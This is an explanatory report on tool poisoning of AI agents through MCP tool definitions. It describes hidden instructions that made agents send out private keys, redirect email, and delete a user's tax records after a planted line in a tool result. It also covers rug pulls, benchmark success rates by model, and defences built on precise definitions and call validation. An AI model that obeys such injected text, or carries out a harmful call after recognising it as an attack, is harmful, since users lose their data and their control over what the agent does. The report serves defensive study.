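# Preventing tool poisoning with unambiguous tool definitions and contextual validation of tool calls

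## What is tool poisoning, and why does a tool's description matter?

Tool poisoning is an attack on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools in several steps. A tool is software that does something the model cannot do alone, such as looking up today's weather, reading a file or sending an email. The model learns what a tool does from a definition written by the tool's supplier. The attacker puts malicious or misleading content in this definition to steer the model, so the code behind the tool can be entirely ordinary.

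There are two kinds of defence against tool poisoning. One makes tool definitions precise, stable and consistent with the code. The other checks each call the model proposes against the user's request before the call runs. Both are hard to understand without knowing how a model comes to call a tool.

### How an agent calls a tool

The common way to connect agents to outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, counted 29,242 GitHub repositories in its official registry. A server, in MCP's vocabulary, is a program that offers tools; it may run on the user's own computer or on somebody else's. The user works in an application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant, and the application keeps a connection open to each server. The official overview,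 Model Context Protocol (2026), sets out the sequence:

1. The application asks every connected server for its tools, and each server sends back a list of definitions.
2. The application joins these lists into one registry and puts it into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it produces anything. Anthropic, for one, builds a special system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of the context) out of the definitions.
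3. The user asks for something. The model works out whether it needs a tool, picks one by its definition, and writes a structured request with the tool's name and a value for each argument.
4. The application routes the request to the right server, which runs the tool.
5. The result goes back into the conversation. The model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself; it only emits a request, and other software acts on it. So between steps 3 and 4, the application has the proposed call as plain data and has not yet run it. Developers can refuse bad calls at that point.

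Here is a short, harmless definition in the form that MCP uses:

```json
{
  "name": "get_forecast",
  "description": "Return tomorrow's forecast for one city.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string", "description": "For example, Oslo" },
      "units": { "type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"] }
    },
    "required": ["city"]
  }
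}
```

The **name** identifies the tool, and the model has to repeat it exactly to call it. The **description** is free text on what the tool does and when to use it. The **input schema** is a machine-readable list of the arguments, with their types and permitted values. If a user asks whether to pack a coat for Oslo, the model can match the question to the description and request `get_forecast` with the city set to Oslo.

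Software can reject a request with `units` set to "kelvin" without understanding anything about weather, because that value breaks the schema. The description has no comparable rules to check. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that MCP does not limit the description's length or content, and that the frameworks developers use to build agents copy it word for word into the model's context. The schema also contains free text, such as the note beside `city` above, and an attacker can write there too.

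### What the model sees and what the user sees

The model reads a tool's definition but never its code. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the description a trust boundary because the model has nothing else to go on when it selects a tool. A programmer who doubted the documentation could open the source file, but the model takes `get_forecast` to be a weather tool because its supplier described it as one.

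The supplier's tool description also enters the same context as the user's messages, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish a request from its user from information about a tool. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, wrote in April 2025 that models will trust anything that can send them convincing-sounding text.

Users cannot be relied on to notice a poisoned tool description. MCP's specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), recommends that there always be a human able to deny a call and that applications show which tools the model can use, but applications follow these recommendations unevenly. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven MCP applications and found that users typically do not see a tool's full description while the agent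 is working. Some applications display descriptions on a settings page when the user first adds a server. The approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline contained every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to read the long ones. Five of the seven applications did not check the text of a definition before passing it to the model.

Many applications do not ask for approval before running a tool call. Yao and colleagues traced the source code of 41 popular open-source applications and toolkits for building agents, and found that 32 had no approval step by default. Of those 32, 16 are toolkits whose makers leave approval to the developers who build on them. The other 16 are among the 25 finished applications in the study. Where an approval dialog does appear, the person approving the call usually has less information about the tool than the model that proposed the call.

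### The disclosure of April 2025

Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer named the problem in *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, a company that built security software for agents. They prepared a server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a widely used AI coding program. The tool did add numbers, but its description also contained instructions for the model to collect private files and pass their contents in an extra text argument. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the user's private login key and a configuration file of the kind that often stores passwords for other services, then sent both to the server.

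Cursor did ask the user to confirm the call. The dialog showed a summary, and even its expanded view left out the stolen key.

In a second experiment, they connected the agent to two servers, a trusted one with a tool for sending email and a malicious one with another addition tool. The malicious tool's description contained false rules about how the email tool had to work. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker's address, even when the user had specified the recipient, and the change was visible only in the arguments of the call. The addition tool didn't have to be used for this to work, as long as its definition was in the context.

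These demonstrations used one product and servers built for the purpose, and Invariant Labs did not report how often they failed. They showed that the attack was possible. Shaikh and Montaruli report later success rates, their own and other researchers', that range from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the model and the test. Invariant Labs already recommended much of what later defenders developed: showing users the whole description, pinning each definition with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does), and controlling what data may pass between servers.

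### Explicit, implicit and cross-tool poisoning, and the rug pull

Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" to describe attacks that use hidden instructions. Researchers have since applied it to other attacks as well, and the varieties need separate names because they require different defenses.

**Explicit poisoning** gives the model instructions. The addition tool that asked for private files is the standard example.

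**Implicit poisoning** uses false or exaggerated claims rather than instructions. Ye and colleagues report a case involving Context7 and Exa, which both run MCP servers that fetch current documentation for programmers. Context7's tool is named `query-docs`, and Exa's is named `get_code_context_exa`. Exa described its tool as providing the "highest quality" and "freshest context", and included rules that strongly encouraged models to use it for any task involving code. With both servers connected, a user could follow Context7's own guidance and ask for Context7 by name, and the model might still call Exa's tool. No one lost a password, but the user's explicit choice was ignored. Where a supplier charges for each call, a description that attracts calls also earns the supplier money.

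This case does not fit neatly under implicit poisoning, because rules that urge a model to use a tool are close to instructions. When Ye and colleagues sorted seven published attacks, they classed a description with the words "MUST USE" as explicit. The supplier also need not be acting in bad faith, since ordinary marketing copy could produce the same effect. That is a large part of why implicit poisoning is hard to detect. A filter that looks for suspicious commands finds only a boast, and somebody has to compare the boast with the code to know whether it is false.

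In **cross-tool poisoning**, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool, as the addition tool's description did with the email tool. This is possible because the application joins all the definitions into one registry in step 2 of the sequence above, so the model reads text from an untrusted server together with the definitions of trusted tools. Shaikh and Montaruli note that some researchers reserve the word "implicit" for attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Those attacks count as cross-tool poisoning here, whatever their wording.

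A **rug pull** is a change to a tool definition after the user has approved it. Suppose a user reads and approves a harmless description of `get_forecast`. A week later, the server returns the same name and schema, but the description now includes an instruction to forward the user's calendar. MCP allows definitions to change so that suppliers can add features and withdraw broken tools. A server can announce that its tool list has changed, but only to applications that subscribed to such notices, and the notice does not contain the new text. According to the official MCP overview, the application then fetches the new list and immediately updates the model's tools. The overview describes no step where the user approves the changes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, relays four reasons why rug pulls work: suppliers can alter a server's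 behaviour at will, nobody keeps checking that a definition is still the one the user accepted, a change does not trigger a new approval, and the attacker exploits trust that the tool has already earned.

The terms overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Explicit" and "implicit" describe the wording, "cross-tool" describes which tool the agent misuses, and "rug pull" describes the timing. One attack can be explicit, cross-tool and a rug pull. Invariant Labs warned of that combination in particular, because the user's log would then show only trusted tools.

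### Three causes of a wrong call

When an agent makes a bad tool call, a defender has to consider whether the cause was an honest but vague definition, a dishonest definition, or a malicious tool result.

Vague definitions are probably the most ordinary of these. Ye and colleagues describe a server for editing Excel spreadsheets that has a tool for writing formulas, `apply_formula`, and a general tool for writing data, `write_data_to_excel`. The formula tool validates a formula before writing it, but its description was terse and lacked details about the arguments. When asked to put the sum of five cells into a sixth, the agent chose the general tool and so bypassed the validation. Neither description was meant to deceive, but the general tool's was fuller, which made it look like the better match. Thin documentation is also common on servers that people use. Of the 52 tools that Ye and colleagues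 examined, 19 had only minimal descriptions and seven did not describe their arguments at all. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) treats tool selection as the bottleneck of the whole workflow, because when the model picks the wrong tool, the remaining steps are useless, however well they run.

A dishonest definition is written to cause a wrong call, and every kind of tool poisoning described above uses one. The model cannot tell it from a vague definition, because in both cases the text does not match what the tool does or what the user wants, and the model can judge only by the text.

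A malicious tool result can mislead an agent even when the tool definitions are flawless. Yao and colleagues gave agents a small note-keeping server and had the user ask them to list the notes and delete the one titled "old draft". The listing tool returned the titles, as its definition promised, but the researchers had planted a request after them to delete the user's 2025 tax records as well. Four of the five inexpensive models they tested deleted the records, in about half of their runs. An attacker doesn't need to own a server to do this and only has to get text into something a legitimate tool will fetch, such as a web page, an email or a shared document.

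Precise definitions directly address vagueness. If the description of `apply_formula` had mentioned validation and explained its arguments, the agent would have had a reason to choose it. Precise definitions help against dishonesty only if someone other than the supplier controls the text, by deriving it from the code or comparing it with the code, and the text does not change after approval. They do not help against the planted line in the note list, because both definitions in that example were already true.

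The other family of defence, strict contextual validation, checks before a tool call runs that the tool, its arguments and its effects fit the user's request and the task so far, and refuses the call if they do not. The check applies whether the model was misled by a tool's description or by a result. In either case, an email to an address the user never gave does not fit the request, and neither does a private key included in a call to an addition tool. Part of the check is argument grounding, which requires each argument value to trace back to the user's request or an earlier result. Grounding alone is too weak, as the note list shows, because the attacker placed the tax records in an earlier result. The check should still refuse to delete them because the user asked to delete only one note and named it.

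Validation helps least when the wrong call is plausible. Writing a sum into the correct cell with the wrong Excel tool still fits the request, and so does fetching documentation through Exa, unless the user had named Context7. In such cases the error is in the choice between two tools that could both do the job, and it is better corrected by rewording their definitions.

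## How often does tool poisoning work on current agents, and who defends against it?

Invariant Labs showed in April 2025 that tool poisoning could work, but gave no success rate. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli of the software company Dynatrace published a much broader test. They ran 45 attack scenarios against every combination of 18 models and 12 agent frameworks, for a total of 9,720 trials. One of the 12 is actually OpenAI's plain API, which they included to see how models behave without a framework. The attack succeeded in 22.9% of the trials that yielded a verdict. The success rate depended mostly on the model, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

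### How a trial is judged

Each trial connected an agent to two servers. The benign server offered five tools, for reading, writing and listing files and for fetching and sending data over the web. The malicious server supplied the poisoned material, which was in a tool description in 26 of the 45 scenarios. The researchers planted a secret in a shared folder and used a separate test server as the attacker's computer, which recorded every request it received. They then gave the agent a harmless task and logged each tool call with its arguments.

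Two checks decide the verdict. One searches the calls that the agent sent off for the attacker's address, the secret or an attempt to read the planted file. The other searches the test server's log for a request that arrived during the trial. A hit on either counts as a successful attack, so the 2,113 successes rest on evidence of three different strengths:

| Evidence | Trials | Share of successes | Share of all judged trials |
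|---|---|---|---|
| The secret arrived at the test server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request arrived, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent sent off a call that served the attacker, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

In 1,067 of the trials in the last row, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which were stubs that logged the call and sent nothing on. In another 290 the agent read the planted file and went no further, and in the remaining 14 it used a tool that the scenario had forbidden. The 1,067 trials still matter because a real attacker who runs a server receives the arguments of every call to it. But the verdict required only the address, so some of those calls may have carried nothing of value. The 22.9% is best read as the rate at which agents began to do what the attacker wanted. They verifiably sent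 the secret out in 2.8% of trials.

The counting looks reliable. The overall rate differed by 0.1 percentage points in a second full run, and 93.5% of trials had the same verdict both times. The researchers also reread 1,259 transcripts by hand. They left out 505 trials that crashed or could not run. Counting every crash as resistance would move the total only to 22.4%, and counting every crash as a success would move it only to 24.9%.

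### Results by model

| Model | Successful attacks | Judged trials | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66 | 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
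| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 133 | 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 159 | 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 183 | 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201 | 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 233 | 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Being larger or newer does not by itself protect a model. Attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time against Anthropic's three newest models in the test, compared with 12.5% for its older Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Sonnet 4.5. But Mistral Large 3 did what the attacker wanted about twice as often as Mistral Large 2, and more often than the much smaller Ministral. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company has invested in training its models to resist.

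That is plausible, but the experiment cannot rule out two other explanations. The scenarios come from published attacks, so a model may have seen similar text in training and learned to recognise those particular attacks. The researchers also did not measure how well each model did the same tasks without an attack, and a model that is bad at calling tools would look resistant. Poor tool calling could partly explain the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3 27B.

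The case for Claude Opus 4.8 is stronger, because it explicitly refused in 223 trials and cited the poisoned description as the reason. But recognising an attack does not always stop a model from carrying it out. In four trials, Claude Sonnet 5 called the text a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

All of these figures describe the models as Amazon's cloud service ran them on 22–24 July 2026. Eight of the 18 model names do not point to a fixed version, so the same name may already refer to a different model. The model's own resistance was the only defence that worked deliberately in these trials, but it is risky for agent builders to rely on because no provider guarantees it by contract and an update can change it without notice.

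### Why most frameworks made no difference

Nine of the twelve configurations scored between 23.4% and 26.1%, including OpenAI's plain interface at 25.3%, so using a framework made little difference on average. A statistical test found the differences among the nine well within what chance would produce (p = 0.91), but Shaikh and Montaruli offer the test only as a description because the trials share models and scenarios and so are not independent. Individual models varied more. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 points across these frameworks, and the median model's by about ten.

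Three frameworks fell outside the band, and none of them had inspected a description.

Pydantic AI scored 16.6% because it does not load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious tool took a name that the honest server already used, so loading failed and 250 trials ended before any model had read anything. The study counts those trials as resistance. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate is 25.0%, about the same as the other frameworks', because the name check does not stop a poisoned tool with a unique name. The test design also favors Pydantic AI somewhat. In five other frameworks a name clash would have caused an error or dropped one of the two tools, but the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the malicious definition.

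AG2 scored 4.6%, and no request reached the test server in its trials. The models still wrote the harmful calls, but the part of AG2 that runs them rarely completed the outgoing call. Most of the 37 successes were reads of the planted file. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for safety on this evidence, since a developer who connects the tools differently would let the same calls through. The study did not measure whether legitimate outgoing calls fail as often.

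By contrast, smolagents scored 34.4%. Its agents write Python code, and the model sees each tool as a Python object with documentation. The researchers suspect that models have learned to be careful with tool definitions in the usual structured format but are less careful when tools are presented as Python objects.

### Which attacks worked best

The broad class of attacks that Shaikh and Montaruli call "tool poisoning", mostly instructions in tool descriptions, succeeded in 27.2% of trials and accounts for 1,460 of the 2,113 successes. Parameter binding, which concerns the values that the model puts into a call's arguments, had the highest success rate of their classes, at 51.9% of 208 judged trials. Running one scenario across all models and frameworks produces 216 trials, so this class seems to consist of a single scenario, which is too little evidence to conclude that half of all such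 attacks work.

Text hidden in invisible characters never worked in 209 trials. Instructions in a language other than English worked in 66.0% of trials, a higher rate than for any class in the breakdown (the study files them under the broad class), so a filter or training set that covers mainly English leaves a serious gap. "Dynamic registration" worked in 3.8%, but the researchers only wrote in the tool's description that it had been registered on the fly. They did not test the mechanism itself, so the low rate does not show that agents are safe from tools that appear or change during a session.

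### An earlier benchmark with higher rates

A year earlier, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported much higher figures in *MCPTox*. They tested 20 model settings on 1,348 malicious cases written around 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. The attack success rate averaged 36.5% and was highest, at 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8's 223 refusals in 530 trials suggest that some models now refuse more often.

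The two studies count successful attacks differently. Wang and colleagues placed a poisoned definition in the model's context beside a server's real tools, gave the model a user's request, and scored the call it wrote without running it. Shaikh and Montaruli counted a call only if the framework sent it. The framework may reject the tool's name or fail to carry out the call, as Pydantic AI and AG2 did. An attack may also need two steps, such as reading a file and then sending its contents, and the agent may stop after the first. For the same model and attack, the rate of written calls will therefore be at least as high as the rate of executed calls.

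It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains, because the models and scenarios also differ. The studies define success differently too, but that difference should narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent misused a *legitimate* tool. They counted a call to the poisoned tool itself as a failure because they considered such a call not stealthy. The largest group of successes in the later study, the 1,067 calls to the malicious server's own tools, would mostly have failed that test. The attack success rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 70.9% in the first study and 3.6% in the second, so a single rate means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

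Two findings from MCPTox hold up well regardless. The most effective attacks kept the model's choice of tool but changed one argument, such as an email's recipient. These succeeded in 46.7% of cases, against 36.7% and 26.7% for the two kinds that made the agent call an unrelated tool. Such a call looks right except for one value, which is a strong reason to trace each value to its origin. Wang and colleagues also took attack texts from a benchmark for malicious tool results and put them in tool descriptions, where they succeeded only 0.1% of the time, against 41.8% on the same model for attacks written for descriptions. An agent that passes a test for malicious tool results may therefore still fail one for malicious tool descriptions, and vice versa.

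Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to mislead because they follow instructions better. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the attack success rate for the Qwen3 models by 27.8 points. Mistral's newer results fit that pattern, but Anthropic's do not, so a more capable model is not necessarily easier to poison.

### What the frameworks' code checks

Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of the eleven real frameworks and found that none checks a tool description before passing it into the model's context. The frameworks do not scan descriptions for instructions, web addresses or encoded text, and they do not limit their length. None lets a developer restrict the model to approved descriptions, and none compares a server's current list of tools with the previous one.

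Several agent frameworks have features that a buyer could easily mistake for a defence against tool poisoning. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call before it runs, but doesn't tell them that a tool description prompted it. Confirmation can still stop a bad call if the arguments are visibly wrong. smolagents can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage code can do, but this does not keep poisoned text away from the model. Pydantic AI checks that definitions and arguments have the right structure, but a malicious sentence in a description field passes because it is valid text.

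### Five reports and five rejections

The two researchers sent five reports of their findings to four organisations before publication. The organisations rejected all five, some for better reasons than others.

When the maintainers of the official MCP software kit received a report about rug pulls, they answered that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls, not a notification the attacker controls". The host is the application the user works in. LangChain received two reports. It answered the first by saying that its library should pass on the information exactly as the server supplies it and is not the place for validation. The second was about a function that silently skips checking arguments against the input schema for every MCP tool, and LangChain closed it as working as intended.

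Microsoft, responding about its AutoGen framework, pointed out that the attacker must already control the MCP server and that AutoGen's documentation describes servers as trusted. (The trials covered AG2, which is a separate project from AutoGen.) deepset, the company behind Haystack, similarly expects users to vet a third-party server as they would other outside services, but it promised to make the consequences clearer in its documentation.

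The vendors' five rejections are more defensible than they may appear. A general-purpose library has no access to the user's request, so it cannot check whether a call fits it. It also cannot easily distinguish malicious sentences from honest ones, since good descriptions also contain instructions about when to use a tool. The researchers' own simple scanner caught fewer than half of the scenarios and flagged some harmless descriptions. The MCP maintainers are also right that nobody should rely on an attacker to announce a change. They recommend reviewing each call in the application instead. This is close to strict contextual validation, which has to happen where the user's request is available.

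Their case is weaker for two checks that require no judgement about language. A library can compare a tool's current definition with the one the user approved, without waiting for a notice from the server. It can also check arguments against a schema, and it is hard to see why LangChain would want to skip that.

Telling users to trust only good servers would work better if a server could affect only how the agent uses that server's own tools. A user who installs a weather server trusts it to report the weather, but cross-tool poisoning lets it also affect how the agent uses the email tool, which the user probably didn't agree to.

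Yao and colleagues' survey of approval steps showed that the review the MCP maintainers count on is often missing in practice. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that the parties at each layer shift responsibility for the attack to the next, and no one accepts it.

### What the MCP specification requires

Shaikh and Montaruli write that the Model Context Protocol specification leaves security to implementers and sets no mandatory requirements for handling tool descriptions. They cite the November 2024 version as current. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the latest revision is dated 28 July 2026, four days after their trials ended, and replaces one from November 2025. The maintainers plan the next revision for 30 March 2027. The current text is more specific than the researchers' summary, but it still sets no mandatory requirements for handling descriptions.

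The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification sets binding security duties for servers but only recommendations for applications. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call their tools, and sanitise outputs. Applications SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending a call, check results before the model reads them, and keep a log. This division is reasonable for most purposes but nearly useless against tool poisoning, because the attacker runs the server that has the binding duties.

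Applications have a few binding duties, including that they MUST treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Annotations are optional labels in a tool's definition, such as "read-only" or "destructive". In a March 2026 blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers stress that every annotation is a hint, with no guarantee that it matches what the tool does. An application that skips confirmation for any tool labelled read-only therefore lets the tool's supplier decide whether the user is asked for confirmation.

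Another binding rule in Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) is that software MUST NOT automatically fetch material that a schema references elsewhere on the internet. This helps with rug pulls, since a supplier could otherwise get a harmless schema approved and later change the part hosted on another site.

The same document says that a server states its own name and version, that nobody verifies them, and that implementers SHOULD NOT use them for security decisions. An application that approves "the GitHub server" by name alone has therefore approved any server that uses that name. For tools with identical names, the specification suggests putting a server identifier in front of each, which makes it clearer which tool the model has chosen. But both tools then load, so a framework that followed this advice would lose the accidental protection that Pydantic AI showed in the trials.

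Since July, a server also MUST NOT vary its list of tools from one connection to another, or as a side effect of other requests. In principle, a security scanner that connects separately should now see the same definitions as the user's application. But the list may still change over time or depend on the user's permissions, and a malicious server can ignore the rule.

The Model Context Protocol's user consent requirement is weaker than it looks. The overview in the November 2025 revision of its *Specification* (2025) says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but under the same page's rules "must" is binding only when capitalized, and here it is in lower case. The page also states that MCP cannot enforce principles like this one at the protocol level. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July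 revision as shifting critical security responsibilities further onto developers and platform operators.

### What the NSA and OWASP advise

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026), the US National Security Agency, which advises government and the defence industry on cybersecurity, tells organisations to go beyond the specification's own suggestions. It advises them to validate the arguments of every call against a well-defined schema, expected ranges and the context in which the data will be used. This advice is close to the second family of defences in this report. The agency's example is a mathematics tool whose numerical input and output look valid while another argument makes it read or write files. A schema check alone would pass that call. The agency also wants software to block or restrict passing on values whose source is ambiguous, which is the concern behind argument grounding.

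Much of the NSA's remaining advice assumes that some bad calls will get through. It recommends that organisations run each tool in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible, keep tools for public data apart from tools for sensitive data, filter outgoing traffic to allow only known destinations, and log every call with its exact arguments. It also advises caution with the automatic discovery of new tools unless organisations can verify where a tool came from. Finally, it recommends cryptographic signatures on messages. A signature proves who sent a definition and that nobody altered it on the way, but an attacker can still sign a false description of his own tool.

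The guidance also describes a rug pull. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server presented a harmless description when the user installed it, then replaced it after the second use. The new description led the agent to hand over the user's messages through the trusted server without notifying the user. The agency does not recommend pinning each definition with a hash, even though Invariant Labs had recommended this a year earlier.

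OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, includes tool poisoning as item MCP03 in its top ten for MCP, which is still in beta. Its definition is wider than the one used here because it covers attackers who compromise tools, plugins or their outputs, and so includes malicious tool results. False descriptions and malicious results call for different defences, so MCP03 is a poor guide to which one an organisation needs. Under another item, MCP08, OWASP asks for detailed, immutable logs of tool calls and changes to the context.

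Microsoft's *MCP03*, its guide to the item, gives more concrete advice. In production, an organisation should allow only tools from an approved registry and review any change to a tool's description or behaviour. It should also monitor what tools do when they run, since a tool for summarising documents has no reason to contact outside websites, and block outgoing traffic to unknown destinations by default. Microsoft rejected the AutoGen report because AutoGen treats servers as trusted, which is consistent with this advice if the organisation that deploys the agent is responsible for the checks.

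## How is an unambiguous tool definition written?

A tool definition is unambiguous when someone who has read nothing else would know when to call the tool and what to put in each argument. A definition passes the "intern test" in OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* if an intern could use the function correctly with only the information that the model gets. If the intern would have to ask questions, the definition should include the answers.

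This payment tool, constructed for this text, fails the test:

```json
{
  "name": "payment",
  "description": "Handles payments.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "details": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

An intern would ask whether the tool only sends money or can also look up past payments, whether `to` takes a name or an account number, and whether 120 means euros, dollars or cents. The schema doesn't specify any of this, and it accepts a call with no arguments because it doesn't list any as required. The gaps also help attackers, because nothing in this definition would contradict another tool's description if it claimed that `to` must always contain a certain account number.

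### The name

The model picks a tool by repeating its name, so the name should fit only one action. `send_payment` is clearer than `payment`, which could cover anything to do with money. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends names of up to 128 characters that are unique within a server and contain only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. It treats names as case-sensitive, so `getUser` and `getuser` are different tools, but no server should offer both. Model providers may have stricter rules. Anthropic's *Define tools* allows up to 64 characters and no dots, so an application would have to rename `admin.tools.list`, one of the specification's examples, before a Claude model could call it.

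*From Docs to Descriptions* found repeated tool names on 73% of 10,831 MCP servers. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* recommends the usual remedy, which is to prefix each tool's name with its service, as in `asana_search` and `jira_search`. In Anthropic's tests, the choice between a prefix and a suffix made a noticeable difference, and the better choice varied by model.

Anyone can name a tool `asana_search`, so a prefix identifies a tool's supplier only if the application adds it, using its own record of which server sent the definition.

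### Purpose, and when not to use the tool

Anthropic considers a detailed description by far the most important factor in how well a model uses a tool. It asks for at least three or four sentences covering what the tool does, when to use it and when not to, what each argument means, and any limitations. Developers easily forget to say when not to use a tool, but this helps most when two tools overlap, like the two Excel tools in Ye and colleagues' example.

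OpenAI bills tool definitions as input, so longer descriptions cost more, and they also take up room in the context. *From Docs to Descriptions* lists concision among its quality criteria, alongside avoiding vague words like "maybe". A few extra sentences are still worth the added cost for a tool that moves money.

OpenAI also recommends using the system prompt to explain when to use each function. This matters for security because the application's developer writes the system prompt, while the supplier writes the tool's description. A supplier knows its tool's limits best, but it has an interest in the model preferring its tool to a competitor's, as Exa did in the Context7 case. Rules for choosing between suppliers therefore belong in the system prompt.

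### Side effects and tool annotations

A description should state what the tool changes and whether anyone can undo it. MCP also has a machine-readable way to give part of this information, the annotations mentioned earlier. Four of them describe behaviour, and Model Context Protocol's blog post of March 2026 sets out their defaults and uses:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default | What an application might do with it |
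|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip confirmation if yes |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties or content? | Yes | Examine the result for untrusted content |

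Annotations default to the most cautious values, so an unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. But applications differ in how strictly they follow these defaults, and when the post appeared, no MCP application displayed annotations in its approval prompts. An honest author should still set annotations, because an application that trusts the server can then ask for confirmation only where it matters.

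None of the four hints shows whether a change can be reversed. A payment adds an entry to a ledger and deletes nothing, so an author could label it non-destructive in good faith, even though the money has left the account. It is safer to leave `destructiveHint` at "yes" and to write in the description that the tool cannot recall a payment.

Annotations also describe each tool on its own, but a tool that searches emails becomes much more dangerous when the same agent can read web pages written by strangers and send data out. Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". GitHub and OpenAI have proposed further annotations for trust and sensitivity, which could let an application detect this combination. According to the Model Context Protocol group that works on annotations, the proposal was still a draft in spring 2026.

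### Arguments

A tool definition needs to state each argument's meaning, its source, and, if it is a quantity, its unit. *From Docs to Descriptions* found wrong parameter meanings on 3,449 of the servers it studied, so errors in this part of a definition are common.

A parameter's name can convey much of its meaning. Anthropic recommends `user_id` over `user`, since `user` could be a name, an email address or a number. Units belong in the name too. If a parameter is called `amount_cents`, a person approving the call or reading the log will see the unit even if they never open the description.

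An unambiguous definition states where the model should get each argument's value and what it should do if it can't find one. Anthropic warns that its smaller Haiku models may infer missing arguments, which is tolerable for a weather unit but not for a bank account. For a payment, the best source of the account number is the user's saved list of suppliers. If the model may take it from an invoice or an email, anyone who can send the user a forged invoice can choose where the money goes. Stating the source also lets strict contextual validation check the value against it.

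Readable identifiers usually help. Anthropic found that replacing long random codes with meaningful names, or even simple numbering, made Claude more accurate at retrieving information. Payments are an exception, because two suppliers can share a name but not an account number.

Examples can clarify a complicated format. Anthropic's interface has a separate field for them and rejects any example that doesn't match the schema, while OpenAI warns that examples may hurt reasoning models' performance. An author should never use a working account number as an example, since a model might copy it into a real call.

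### Results and errors

A definition can include an **output schema**, which describes what the tool returns. Under MCP, a server that provides a schema MUST return structured results that match it, and applications SHOULD check that they do. *From Docs to Descriptions* counted 3,093 servers that did not describe their return values at all.

A payment tool needs to return only an identifier and a status from a fixed list. Short, structured results are easier for the model to use and leave less room for the planted instructions that misled agents in Yao and colleagues' note-keeping test. However, any field that accepts free text can still carry an instruction.

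MCP distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for instance because it named an unknown tool, and a model can rarely fix that. A tool execution error comes back as a result marked `isError`, with text that should help the model correct itself. The specification's example is a message that the departure date must be in the future, with the current date included. Anthropic likewise recommends specific, actionable messages over error codes.

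A payment tool's error messages must also make clear whether the money was sent. If the message is only "timed out", the model may reasonably try again and pay twice. Because a model uses error messages to decide what to do next, a malicious server could use them to steer it. An error message should name the invalid argument and the rule it broke, without directing the model to unrelated tools or asking for more data than the call needs.

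### How a schema removes choices

Software can enforce a schema but not a description, so an author should move as much as possible from the description into the schema. The main devices are these:

- **Types** (`type`) separate numbers from text. An `integer` also excludes fractions, which is useful for an amount in cents.
- **Required fields** (`required`) stop the model from leaving out an argument and letting the server guess.
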